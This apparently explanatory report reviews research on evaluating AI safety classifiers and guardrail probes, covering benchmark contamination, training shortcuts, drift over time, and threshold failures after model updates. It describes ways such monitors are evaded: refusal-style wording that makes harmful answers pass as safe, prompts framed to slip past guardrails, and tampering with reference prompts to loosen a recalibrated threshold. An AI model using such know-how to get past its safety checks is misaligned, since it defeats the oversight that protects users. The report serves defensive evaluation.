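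In contrast, Liu also found a case where having seen the attacks in training showed no benefit. PIGuard's training data contain 53 of the 62 attack instructions in another benchmark, InjecAgent, but only as short prompts. When Liu placed all 62 inside the data that tools return to an agent, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the inputs with an attack from its training data and 55.8% of the rest. Only nine attacks were absent from the training data, so the comparison could have missed a small benefit.

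Developers can also overfit to a benchmark by repeatedly using it to choose between versions. Suppose that 20 versions of a classifier all have a true recall of 80%, and the developer tests each on 135 harmful prompts. If their errors are independent, the best score will average about 86% through luck alone. Real versions share many errors, so the inflation is usually smaller. Górski and colleagues acknowledge that their own results have this bias, because they selected their best model on the same benchmark they used to compare it with a rival.

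Oblakov and colleagues kept 156 Russian dialogues out of development and scored the finished model on them once. The model missed 9.0% of the harmful requests, which was no worse than on the development sets. But it flagged 40 of the 71 safe replies, or 56%, compared with 4% and 19% on the development sets. The safe replies all continued a role-play, so the 56% may not apply to ordinary answers, but the test did reveal a weakness that had not appeared on the development sets.

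### Shortcuts in the training data

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has little to do with harm. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) traces one shortcut to how developers collect example answers. The harmless answers often come from safety-trained models, which tend to refuse, and the harmful ones from models without safety training. A classifier can then learn that the wording of a refusal means an answer is safe. The researchers tested whether adding such wording to a harmful answer could change the verdict to harmless in nine variants from six families of guard model, and found the weakness in varying degrees.

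*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) describes similar shortcuts based on repeated phrases and on where in the prompt an instruction appears. The paper attributes them to a lack of harmless examples that resemble attacks in the training data.

To test whether a classifier relies on a suspected shortcut, a developer can write pairs of inputs that differ only in the suspected feature and count how often the verdict changes. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation doesn't require the developer to suspect a particular feature first, because it removes everything peculiar to one dataset from the training data.

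### Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) applies this method to classifiers of malicious prompts. Fomin works at Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. The study combines 18 datasets totaling about 105,000 samples, 47% of them malicious. The malicious samples include harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract hidden information. The harmless ones include office emails and ordinary questions to chatbots.

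Fomin merged one very small dataset into a similar larger one, which left 17 datasets. Six of these contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. In those eleven, a classifier that recognises the dataset can label every prompt correctly without detecting any attack.

The main classifier is a linear probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. For each dataset D_i, Fomin trains a probe f on all the other datasets and tests it on D_i:

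LODO_i = Metric(f trained on every dataset except D_i, tested on D_i)

With 17 datasets, this means training 17 probes. AUROC requires both harmful and harmless examples, so Fomin pools the scores from all 17 tests before calculating it.

The probe's AUROC was 0.996 under ordinary five-fold cross-validation but 0.912 under leave-one-dataset-out evaluation. The chance that a random harmless prompt outscores a random malicious one therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. This drop did not appear on the official test splits that come with some of the datasets, where the AUROC was 0.997. Pooling the scores may explain part of the drop, because they came from 17 separately trained probes and aren't necessarily on the same scale.

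The gap appeared with all four of the main models whose activations Fomin used:

| Model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, leave-one-dataset-out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

Single-class datasets make shortcuts easy, but they explain only part of the drop in accuracy on unseen datasets. On five datasets that mix malicious and harmless prompts, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower under leave-one-dataset-out evaluation. Results for any one dataset are also hard to predict. When InjecAgent was left out of training, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the InjecAgent attacks, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

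Leaving one dataset out for testing still requires a search for duplicates, because copies of its samples in other datasets stay in the training data and make the test slightly too easy. Fomin found that 10.5% of the samples had exact duplicates in another dataset, all of them harmless prompts.

### Measuring which features are shortcuts

To look for shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many separate features, each ideally corresponding to one concept. A classifier trained on these features gives feature j a weight w_j. Fomin then compares that weight with the weight the same feature gets when each dataset is left out:

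retention of feature j = the smallest value, over all datasets D_i, of (weight without D_i ÷ weight with all datasets)

For example, if a feature has a weight of 4.0 with all the data, 3.6 in most of the other runs and 0.4 when one dataset is missing, its retention is 0.1. Nearly all of its value as a predictor depends on that dataset.

Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By that standard, 28% of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B and 44% were for Gemma-3-27B. For Llama, the share falls to 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and rises to 56% with a cut-off of 0.7.

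Eight of Llama's 14 shortcut features fired at similar rates on malicious and harmless prompts, so a developer might have suspected them anyway. The other six fired much more often on malicious prompts and looked like real signs of an attack, but one of those six kept only 3% of its weight when Fomin removed one dataset.

Fomin doesn't claim that these features cause the gap. Removing all 14 changed AUROC by only about 0.1 points, apparently because other features carry the same information. A separate classifier could identify the source dataset of 96.6% of samples, compared with 5.6% by guessing. The samples therefore contain plenty of information that could be used for shortcuts, but this result doesn't show how much the safety classifier relies on it.

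### Remedies that did not close the gap

Fomin tried seven standard remedies. The changes are in percentage points of the overall leave-one-dataset-out score.

| Remedy | Change |
|---|---|
| Training the classifier so that its internal representation hides the dataset's identity | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Giving samples from small datasets more weight, in inverse proportion to dataset size | −1.0 |
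| The same, using the square root of dataset size | −0.5 |
| Giving attack categories equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balancing malicious and harmless samples within each dataset | 0.0 |
| Removing 22 shortcut features (tested on Gemma-3-27B) | +0.7 |

Fomin didn't tune these methods exhaustively, so more tuning might improve one of them. The most informative result came from removing the 16 directions, which raised recall by 21.4 points on one dataset of injected emails and lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. The information that identifies a dataset seems to overlap with the information that identifies an attack, so a developer can't simply delete one and keep the other.

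Zizzo and colleagues found a similar problem in text classifiers. They removed duplicates within and across datasets, then tested on a group of datasets held out of training. Recall fell from 91.7% to 74.7% for a classifier based on BERT, a small language model, and from 61.8% to 39.6% for a simpler one that uses only which words occur. Recall fell less for a third classifier, based on DeBERTa, from 96.3% to 91.0%, but its published precision implies that its false-positive rate rose from about 0.4% to 2.9%, which recall does not measure.

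On the unfamiliar datasets, the classifiers based on small language models still did about as well as many of the larger guards in the comparison. Zizzo and colleagues suggest that either the public datasets cover real attacks well enough that a small classifier is sufficient, or they are too limited to show the advantage of a large one.

Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation also depends on which datasets are available. If two were built in the same way, leaving one out barely changes the training data, and the result will be too optimistic. Leaving out a whole category of attack is stricter. Accuracy on plain harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6% when Fomin left both datasets of such requests out of training together instead of one at a time. Neither test measures how well the classifier would hold up against an attacker who adapts to it.

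### Public prompts against new ones

Writing new prompts avoids dependence on existing datasets. Young tested ten guardrails on 1,445 prompts, 1,300 from public collections and 145 new. Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter version was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy dropped to 33.8% on the new ones. The accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 fell from 51.1% to 24.8%.

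These figures reflect the share of harmless prompts in each set as well as how well a classifier generalises. The public set is 38% harmless and the new set is 7% harmless, so a classifier that allowed every prompt would have an accuracy of 38% on the first and 7% on the second. The drop of more than 31 points would look like poor generalisation, even though the classifier treated both sets identically.

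Recall on the harmful prompts alone is a fairer comparison. The paper doesn't report it separately for the two sets, but readers can calculate it from the tables.

The listed sources add up to 610 harmless prompts and 1,545 prompts in all, but the stated totals are 510 and 1,445. The stated totals fit the results. For example, Llama Guard 3 correctly classified 21.8% of harmful prompts and 97.3% of harmless ones, which gives its reported overall accuracy of 48.4% only if there were 510 harmless prompts. The other 935 prompts were harmful, 800 of them public and 135 new.

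For Llama Guard 3, the calculation runs as follows:

1. It blocked 21.8% of the 935 harmful prompts, or 204.
2. It was right about 24.8% of the 145 new prompts, or 36.
3. Ten of the new prompts were harmless. Assume that it allowed all ten, since it allowed 97.3% of harmless prompts overall.
4. It then blocked 26 of the 135 new harmful prompts, a recall of 19%.
5. The other 178 blocked prompts came from the 800 public ones, a recall of 22%.

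The gap shrinks from 26 points to 3. For Qwen3Guard, the same steps start from 767 harmful prompts blocked in total and 49 correct answers on the new set. If it allowed nine of the ten harmless prompts in the new set, in line with its overall rate of 91.2%, it blocked 40 of the 135 harmful prompts there (30%) and 727 of the 800 harmful public prompts (91%). The gap in recall would then be 61 points, slightly larger than the reported gap.

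The assumption about the ten harmless prompts makes little difference to either conclusion. However the classifiers labeled those ten, Qwen3Guard's gap is between 53 and 62 points, and Llama Guard 3's recall on the new prompts is between 3 points lower and 6 points higher than on the public ones.

The table applies the same method to the nine guardrails for which the paper gives both figures. This assumes that each guardrail allowed harmless new prompts at its overall rate. Gaps are in percentage points, and some are slightly off from the columns beside them because of rounding.

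| Guardrail | Reported gap in accuracy | Recall, public | Recall, new | Gap in recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.2, 5B | 6.5 | 50% | 48% | 2 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 9.9 | 59% | 50% | 9 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 26.2 | 22% | 19% | 3 |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 27.8 | 34% | 24% | 9 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3, 8B | 37.9 | 83% | 44% | 39 |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 38.6 | 49% | 23% | 26 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard, 8B | 40.6 | 49% | 19% | 30 |
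| WildGuard, 7B | 45.6 | 85% | 38% | 47 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 57.2 | 91% | 30% | 61 |

With 135 new harmful prompts, the margin of error on each recall is about 7 to 8 points, so chance could explain part or all of each of the four smallest gaps, but not the five largest.

Young recommends judging guardrails mainly by how well they generalise, but a small gap between recall on public and new prompts is a poor guide by itself, because a classifier that blocks nothing has no gap. The four guardrails with the smallest gaps all had mediocre or low recall on the public prompts. The two with the highest recall on the new prompts also mishandled about a third of the harmless prompts in the full test. An operator would do better to compare recall on new prompts at the same false-positive rate, but the published figures don't allow this comparison.

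### What else could explain the drop

Some of the new prompts labeled harmful may not be harmful. The paper's examples include a bereaved customer asking for a late refund, a question about which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, and an apprentice locksmith asking how lockpicking works. Many policies would allow all three. The annotators agreed very closely (kappa of 0.89), but they may have used a standard of harm that the guardrails' developers never adopted.

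Labeling errors are unlikely to explain all of Qwen3Guard's drop in recall. It reached 91% recall on public prompts but blocked about 40 of the 135 new ones. Even if all 40 were harmful, about 91 of the other 95 would have to be harmless for its true recall on the new prompts to match 91%.

A smaller share of wrong labels would still affect measured recall. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reviews 1,420 apparent errors that its own guard model made on public benchmarks. It judges that 77% of the apparent misses were harmless prompts labelled harmful, while only 3% of the apparent false alarms were mislabelled. The developers were judging their own classifier, so 77% is probably an overestimate. If the same share of Qwen3Guard's misses were mislabelled in both of Young's sets, its recall would be about 98% on the public prompts and 65% on the new ones, still a gap of 33 points.

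The new prompts may also be harder. Young wrote them in styles expected to get past guardrails, such as professional and research framing, and acknowledges that this could bias the result. The public prompts are mostly jailbreaks from existing collections. Because the two sets also differ in style, the comparison can't separate the effect of novelty from the effect of difficulty. Prompt format is a less likely cause, since using a different template changed Qwen3Guard's overall accuracy by only about a point.

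Young suggests that contamination may explain the gap but says the study can't prove it. The gap could also come from distribution shift, overfitting to a style of prompt, or real differences in ability. Proving contamination would require searching the training data.

A classifier's score can also drop suddenly because the new prompts aren't the kind of input it was built to flag. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that a detector from the company ProtectAI had a perfect F1 on a benchmark that overlaps with public data and an F1 of zero on 200 unseen prompts, and attributes the drop to memorisation. But the unseen prompts came from JailbreakBench, whose harmful examples are plain requests, and ProtectAI built the detector to catch prompt injection. In Fomin's tests, the same detector flagged 73.6% of jailbreaks but none of the plain harmful requests, so this mismatch may explain its score of zero.

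### What public rankings test

Most public rankings can't reveal any of these problems because they use public prompts. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, by Artificial Analysis, uses as its headline figure the average F1 over three open datasets from 2023 and 2024 (WildGuard's test set, ToxicChat and XSTest), which together contain 7,232 prompts. NVIDIA is a partner in the project and its guardrails are among those ranked, but Artificial Analysis states that it did the analysis independently.

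The published method includes the prompt given to each model, which makes the results easier to reproduce, but it doesn't include private prompts or a search for overlap with the models' training data. Such overlap is a realistic concern with these datasets. Oblakov and colleagues trained on WildGuard's data, so they don't count its test set as an independent check. They also found 3.2% of ToxicChat in their training data. Zizzo and colleagues used part of XSTest to train their classifiers.

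These examples mean that a small lead in average F1 is weak evidence that one guardrail will catch more new attacks than another, although they don't show that any guardrail in the ranking has an inflated score.

Rankings can also change completely from one benchmark to the next. Liu compared the rankings of the 15 detectors on BIPIA and AgentDojo and found a Kendall's tau of 0.01, where 1 means the rankings are identical and values around 0 mean they are unrelated. PIGuard came first on BIPIA but thirteenth on AgentDojo. Liu notes that a 2025 comparison by Mozilla.ai had concluded from BIPIA that PIGuard detects hidden instructions effectively.

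### Building a private test set

An operator can use public rankings to make a shortlist, then test the candidates on a private set. A few hundred harmful prompts are enough for a useful comparison, if the operator builds the set carefully.

1. **Decide the size from the precision needed.** For a recall near 50%, the margin of error is about 8 points with 135 harmful prompts, 5 points with 400 and 3 points with 1,000. A recall for each type of attack needs its own sample, since 50 prompts of one type give a margin of about 14 points. If a classifier flags 1% of 3,000 harmless prompts, its true false-positive rate is probably between 0.6% and 1.4%.

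2. **Include both classes, and report recall and the false-positive rate separately.** Oblakov and colleagues' reserved set had no harmless requests, so it couldn't show how often the model blocked them. Górski and colleagues found that flagging every input as crime gave an F1 of 0.910 on a Polish benchmark in which 97% of the items involve crime.

3. **Write a harmless match for each harmful prompt.** As in training data, the match should share the harmful prompt's subject and form. For their Russian test sets, Oblakov and colleagues paired topics such as drugs and pharmacology. Matched prompts are harder than ordinary traffic, so the operator should score them separately and set the threshold on a large sample of real harmless traffic.

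4. **Vary the difficulty.** Some harmful prompts should be new but plainly worded, and others should use disguises already common in public collections. If recall is low on those as well, the problem isn't just that the test writers invented harder attacks. The writers should work without seeing the classifier's verdicts, because a test in which they adjust their prompts to those verdicts measures something else.

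5. **Have two people label every prompt.** They should work separately from the written policy, without knowing what the writer intended or how any classifier responded. A third person settles disagreements. Reporting recall with and without the disputed prompts shows how much the result depends on them.

6. **Check that the prompts are new.** Writers sometimes reproduce well-known examples from memory. A near-duplicate search against the main public datasets will find the closest copies.

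7. **Limit access and rotate the prompts.** A private set loses value each time someone uses it to choose between versions of a classifier. Prompts sent to a hosted service may also end up in the provider's training data, unless the contract rules that out. One workable schedule is to replace a quarter of the set every three months and move the retired prompts into the training data. Before each change, the operator should score the current classifier on both the outgoing and the incoming prompts. Otherwise a harder batch could look like a decline in the classifier. A separate reserve, scored only once before a major release, gives a check that earlier choices haven't influenced.

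## Measuring how performance falls as a classifier ages

A private test set measures how well a classifier performs on the day of the test, but the same unaltered classifier may do worse six months later. "Age" can refer to four changes around the classifier, which affect different error rates and need different tests.

| What has changed | Usual effect | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers use forms that came after the training data | Recall falls on new attacks | Compare recall on older and newer attacks |
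| A new harm has appeared, or the operator has changed the policy | Errors rise on one topic | Relabel the test set under the current policy and compare topics |
| Ordinary users write different prompts | The false-positive rate moves | Apply the old threshold to older and newer harmless traffic |
| The developer has updated the model that a probe reads | Recall and the false-positive rate both move, up or down | Run the same stored prompts through the old and new models |

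### Four kinds of change

Research on how classifiers age mostly concerns new forms of attack. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* that developers usually calibrate jailbreak defences on a fixed set of known methods, while attackers keep inventing new ones after deployment.

A policy change can make a classifier out of date in a day, even without an attacker. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) added a clause to a written safety policy that made it a violation to agree to help with a harmful request, even if the answer itself contained nothing harmful. On one dataset, two classifiers trained only on harmful content had about 12 points lower recall on the new clause than on the clauses they had learned. WildGuard, whose training data cover such answers, caught 91% of the violations.

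Changes in ordinary traffic mainly affect false positives. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set a jailbreak detector's threshold to flag 5% of a curated collection of harmless instructions. On harmless prompts from real users, the same threshold flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on which of four main models the detector read. The study compared two populations of prompts rather than two dates, so it shows how much a change in harmless prompts can raise the false positive rate, but not how fast such changes happen.

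Updates to the main model affect probes most, because a probe takes that model's activations as input. A separate text classifier that filters inputs gives them the same scores before and after the update, but one that filters outputs may have to score answers written in a different style.

### Why the release date is a poor guide

A new classifier can have old training data. GLiGuard, for example, came out in 2026 but was trained on WildGuard's labels from 2024. The date of the labels matters more than the release date for judging how well it covers current attacks.

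*How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) shows the same effect in the detection of malicious software packages. One detector, Cerebro, did best on packages from 2022, the period its training data match, and worse on later ones. Re-releasing it in 2025 with the same training data would not have helped. The later packages were not obviously harder to detect, since malicious code became simpler and less disguised between 2022 and 2023. An attack can defeat a classifier by differing from its training examples, even if it is no more sophisticated.

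An operator should ask the developer for the dates of the newest attack and the newest harmless traffic in the training data, and for the version of the policy used to label the data. For a probe, the operator also needs the exact version of the main model. The creation date of a synthetic example can be misleading, because a prompt that a language model wrote in 2026 to imitate a 2023 jailbreak adds no information about attacks from 2026.

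### The time-split test, step by step

A time-split test trains a classifier on examples up to one date and scores it on later ones. A random split is no substitute because it puts attacks from the same weeks in both the training and test sets. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) calls this problem temporal bias and notes that data collected at a single moment can't show drift, however the researcher splits them.

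1. **Date every example, harmful and harmless.** The useful date is when the attack first appeared, which may be long before someone added it to a dataset. Copies should share the earliest date. Otherwise an old attack that people are still posting will count as new.

2. **Choose a cutoff and freeze everything at that date.** This covers the training examples, any preprocessing fitted to them, the choice between versions, and the threshold. For a classifier bought from someone else, the cutoff is the date of its newest training data, and only later attacks count towards the test.

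3. **Divide the later examples into windows.** Months are convenient if each one contains enough data. With 400 attacks in a window and a true miss rate of 5%, the margin of error is about 2 points.

4. **Score each window twice.** The first score uses the frozen threshold and shows what the operator would have experienced. For the second, the tester resets the threshold so that the false-positive rate is the same in every window. If the miss rate rises on this second score too, the classifier has become worse at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones.

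5. **Plot the miss rate against the time since the cutoff.** Separate lines for known and new attack families show whether new families explain the rise. Repeating the test from several cutoffs shows whether one unusual month is responsible.

A malware study shows why the first score in step 4 is necessary. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) trained a detector on three months of data and tested it on each later month. The detector's AUROC never fell below 0.9986, but the threshold meant to flag 0.1% of harmless files flagged 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. Over the same period, malware from families absent from training grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's samples. The detector caught 70–96% of this malware, compared with 97–99% of malware from known families.

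Comparisons between training cutoffs are fair only if the training sets are otherwise alike. When testing detectors for malicious web domains, *DRIFT* (2026) standardised each year's training set so that differences in size or class balance wouldn't look like ageing. Miss rates still rose sharply as the gap between training and testing widened.

Performance may not fall steadily, so a fixed loss per month may not summarise the plot well. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026) applied unchanged code-analysis tools to software from different years. For one tool, F1 was on average 0.138 lower across a gap of five years but only 0.045 lower across a gap of six. The averages for different gaps come from different pairs of years, so they reflect the peculiarities of those years as well as the effect of time.

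Live statistics are a weak substitute for dated test sets. Sandoval and Topcu point out that new attacks a classifier misses are counted as allowed traffic, so the block rate doesn't change. They instead monitor traffic with a second set of probes, which use the classifier's own activations to estimate how likely each verdict is to be wrong. To test the monitor, they added gradually increasing amounts of ten kinds of harm that the probes had not seen in training. It raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically once the new material made up 11.5% of the traffic. Many real attacks would never reach that share, so dated test sets are still necessary.

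### What the evidence on jailbreaks shows

*JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) provides the main time-split result on jailbreaks. Its dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, all dated between February and December 2023.

The harmless prompts come from WildChat and have timestamps. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted and voted on jailbreaks. To date them, the team recovered 188 archived copies of the site and treated the day a jailbreak gained the most votes as the day it first appeared. They drew ten jailbreaks for each day of the period. On average, half the draws favoured jailbreaks with many votes, to imitate novices, and the rest favoured those gaining votes fastest, to imitate experienced users. Most of the other jailbreaks are forum posts that the team relabelled by hand. When a jailbreak had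 no harmful request attached, they added a different one each time.

Piet and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the first month of data and tested it, unchanged, on the other nine. At a threshold that flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. At a threshold that flagged 1%, it missed 2.5% of the jailbreaks in the last month, so how fast the classifier appears to age depends on the threshold.

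Much of the decline may have come early. If the miss rate had risen steadily from 0.2% to 5.5%, it would have averaged about 2.9% over the nine months, but the reported average is 4.2%. This inference is tentative because the average has a margin of 2 points across ten random seeds, and the figure for the last month comes from a single run.

The number of jailbreaks also overstates the variety in the test. The 3,000 examples from JailbreakChat are built from only 76 distinct texts. If the detector missed one popular text that made up 5% of a month's examples, the miss rate for that month would rise by five percentage points. Because the daily mix comes from a model of how people choose jailbreaks, the curve is partly a simulation.

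The decline may also look smaller than it really is, because Meta released the Llama 3.2 model behind the detector in 2024, and its general training may have included jailbreaks from the later months of 2023. A strict time-split would need a base model that is also older than the test attacks.

The study covers only single-message, human-written, universal jailbreaks by people who don't know the detector exists. Attackers who can test prompts against a detector don't need to wait nine months for it to age. A new family of attack can also cause a much larger drop than gradual drift. When Piet and colleagues tried two automated methods that were absent from the dataset, even the detector they retrained weekly caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that drew harmful answers.

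Newer papers still cite this experiment as evidence that classifiers degrade, including Sandoval and Topcu in August 2026 and Qian and colleagues in October. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) used real jailbreaks, but inserted them at an artificial point in a stream and didn't show that they were newer than the classifiers' training data. The paper acknowledges that this does not test natural change over time.

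Better data now exist for prompt injection. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) contains 30,552 distinct, dated injections seen in production between September 2025 and September 2026, so researchers can test a detector on attacks that appeared after any cutoff in that year. Because the collection depends partly on pages that a classifier flagged, it probably overrepresents attacks that are easy to detect, and miss rates measured on it may be too low.

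Performance doesn't always fall as a classifier ages. *PP3D* (2025), a study of web pages that manipulate their visitors, tested a detector on attacks collected well after its training data. The detector still caught 97.8% of them at a false-positive rate of 1%. Operators shouldn't treat the figure of 5.5% in nine months as a general rate of decline. But it shows that a detector can decline within months even when attackers ignore it, so a local test is worth running.

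### When the model under a probe changes

A probe can go out of date as soon as the developer replaces the main model. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two models, updated the models in twelve ways and tested the unchanged probes. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 1–3% of cases after quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory, and in 43–54% of cases after fine-tuning.

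The updated activations usually still contained the harm signal. When Duan trained new probes on them, the probes typically recovered 98% of the lost AUROC. Fine-tuning had changed how the model represented that signal, so the old probe's weights no longer matched it.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how many harmless prompts a probe flags if the operator keeps the old threshold after a model update, which Duan did not report. They trained probes on 4,000 labelled prompts, half of them harmful, and set each threshold to flag 1% of a separate set of harmless prompts. They then swapped in the updated model while keeping the probe's weights, layer and threshold. They tested 16 public model updates, two of them on two datasets, for a total of 18 cases. Each result is an average over five versions of the probe and 1,000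 ways of splitting the harmless prompts between setting and testing the threshold.

Replacing the base version of Mistral-7B with the instruction-tuned version raised the false-positive rate the most, from 1.01% to 15.12%. With a million harmless prompts a day, a service would wrongly flag about 151,000 instead of 10,000. AUROC fell by only 0.0058, from 0.9170 to 0.9112, and changed no more than that in any other case. By Duan's criteria, none of the 18 probes had gone stale.

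Recall in that case rose from 39.6% to 79.1%, because the probe was flagging far more inputs, harmful and harmless alike. Recall rose in every case where the false-positive rate at least doubled, so these updates would have looked like improvements if recall were the only measure.

The opposite failure, in which a classifier misses more of the prompts it should block, is more dangerous, and it happened once. When Mistral's instruction-following model went from version 0.1 to 0.2, recall fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while the false-positive rate dropped to about a twentieth of its earlier value and AUROC barely changed. Users would have noticed only that fewer prompts were wrongly blocked.

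Shire and Kim ran the study in two phases with very different results.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | Six from a base model to its instruction-following version, one between two base models | Four new releases of instruction-following models, five steps of further training |
| How the team chose them | No surviving written rule | A rule fixed before any test scores existed |
| Input to the model | Plain prompt | The model's own chat format (except for one base model) |
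| Harmless prompts behind each threshold | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| False-positive rate at least doubled | 8 of 9 cases | 2 of 9 |
| False-positive rate at least halved | 0 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

The study can't establish that the first round of instruction training disrupts probes while later updates mostly don't, because the input format, data and selection of updates differ too. The positions a probe uses also matter. The Phase 2 probes averaged activations over the user's message. In a variant that used only the last position, none of the nine false-positive rates doubled, but two fell by at least half, a failure those cases had not shown with averaging. Layers were also reselected for the variant, so the change in position may not be the only cause.

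Phase 2 is closer to what most operators face, because products usually move from one chat model to the next. Three failures in nine cases justify a check after every update, but nine cases are too few to estimate how often updates cause failures.

Some of the smaller Phase 1 changes are hard to distinguish from noise, because a threshold that flags 1% of 1,000 prompts depends on about ten of them. Shire and Kim therefore tested whether the updated models missed the 1% target by more than the original models did by chance. On the main dataset, two of the seven updates clearly did. Six did when the target was 5%, where each threshold depends on about fifty prompts.

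Shire and Kim also fine-tuned one Mistral model themselves on different datasets. Training on a safety dataset left the false-positive rate about 5.5 times as far from its target, on a logarithmic scale, as training on general instructions. They suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the side the probe treats as harmful. The effect was largest after 25 training steps, so the check is worthwhile even after a small update. They did only one training run per dataset.

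The two studies disagree about how often AUROC falls, and Shire and Kim don't explain why. Part of the difference may come from the choice of layer. Duan counted results from six layers of each model, while Shire and Kim's 18 main cases use the layer that worked best before the update. Shire and Kim also saw larger drops, of up to 0.106, at other layers.

### Why the threshold fails while the ranking survives

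If an update raises every score by the same amount, the order of the scores and the AUROC stay the same, but more prompts are above a fixed threshold.

Suppose that the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update raises every score by *s*, the false-positive rate becomes:

false-positive rate = 1 − Φ(2.33 − *s*)

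Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below *x*. The table also includes harmful prompts, whose scores have the same spread and a mean of 2 before the update. The update shifts both groups' scores by the same amount.

| Change in all scores, in standard deviations | False-positive rate | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.04% | 9% | 0.92 |
| −0.5 | 0.2% | 20% | 0.92 |
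| 0 | 1.0% | 37% | 0.92 |
| +0.5 | 3.4% | 57% | 0.92 |
| +1 | 9.2% | 75% | 0.92 |

These invented curves come close to the largest real case. On them, a rise of 1.3 standard deviations would give a false-positive rate of 15% and a recall of 83%. The measured values were 15.12% and 79.1%.

The relative change in the false-positive rate is larger when the target rate is lower. A rise of half a standard deviation in the scores of benign inputs multiplies a 1% false-positive rate by 3.4 but a 5% rate by only 2.5, which brings them to 3.4% and 12.6%. In Shire and Kim's data, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 cases with a 1% target and in five with a 5% target.

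Real updates also change the spread of the scores. If the standard deviation of the scores for harmless inputs grew by a quarter and their mean stayed the same, the threshold would flag 3.1% of those inputs. Shire and Kim predicted each new false-positive rate from the changes in mean and spread. In 63 Phase 2 comparisons across several layers, the prediction was within a factor of 1.5 of the true change 90.5% of the time, compared with 73.0% when they used the mean alone. Using both mean and spread, the prediction was that close in 77.3% of the 22 comparisons where the rate had moved substantially.

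### Recalibrating after an update

An operator can check for this failure without new labels by running the harmless prompts used to set the original threshold through the updated model and counting how many the probe flags. Across many layers in Phase 1, this check identified 93.6% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved, and raised a false alarm in 11.4% of the others. A check based on Duan's AUROC criteria identified 1.9% of those cases.

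If the count is off target, the operator can recalibrate by rescoring the stored prompts and resetting the threshold. For a 1% target and 1,000 prompts, the threshold should be at about the tenth-highest new score. The operator must have kept the prompts themselves, because the old scores can't be used for this.

In all nine Phase 1 cases, recalibration brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98% and 1.02%, within 2% of the 1% target. A single recalibration is less exact. With 1,000 stored prompts, chance alone can leave the true rate between about 0.5% and 1.7%, and with 5,000, between about 0.7% and 1.3%.

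Recalibration doesn't always restore the earlier recall. In most cases, recall ended up close to its earlier value or above it, but after the largest rise it was 35.1%, compared with 39.6% before the update. When Tehabsim and colleagues recalibrated on real user prompts, false positives came under control, but recall on some attack families was low even where AUROC was high. If recall is too low after recalibration, the probe itself needs attention.

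Duan's proposed repair maps the new activations back towards the old ones, using unlabelled prompts run through both models. It repaired every stale probe by Duan's AUROC standard. But when Shire and Kim tried one common form of the mapping with the old threshold, the false-positive rate was still off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case. An operator who uses such a repair still has to check the threshold.

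#### Tampered reference data

Recalibration can fail if someone tampers with the stored prompts. A 1% target allows ten of 1,000 reference prompts to score at or above the threshold. If someone adds ten harmful prompts with very high scores, those prompts account for all ten, and the threshold moves above the score of every harmless prompt in the set. In Shire and Kim's tests, the recalibrated probes then caught between 0.6% and 1.7% of harmful prompts. In four of the nine cases, five planted prompts were enough to lower recall by 10 points.

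The false-positive rate would look excellent after such tampering, so it would not reveal the tampering. An operator can restrict who may edit the reference set, verify its checksum before each use, and measure recall on separate harmful prompts before deploying the new threshold.

Setting the threshold from recent traffic instead of stored prompts creates another weakness. Shire and Kim tested a method that flags the same share of live traffic before and after an update. When harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% of traffic during the update, recall fell to between 20% and 32%. A wave of attacks during an update would therefore loosen the threshold.

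Stored prompts gradually stop resembling what users write, so an operator can keep two sets. The original prompts show what the model update did, because nothing else has changed. A recent sample that people have checked for harmful material shows whether the threshold still suits current traffic.

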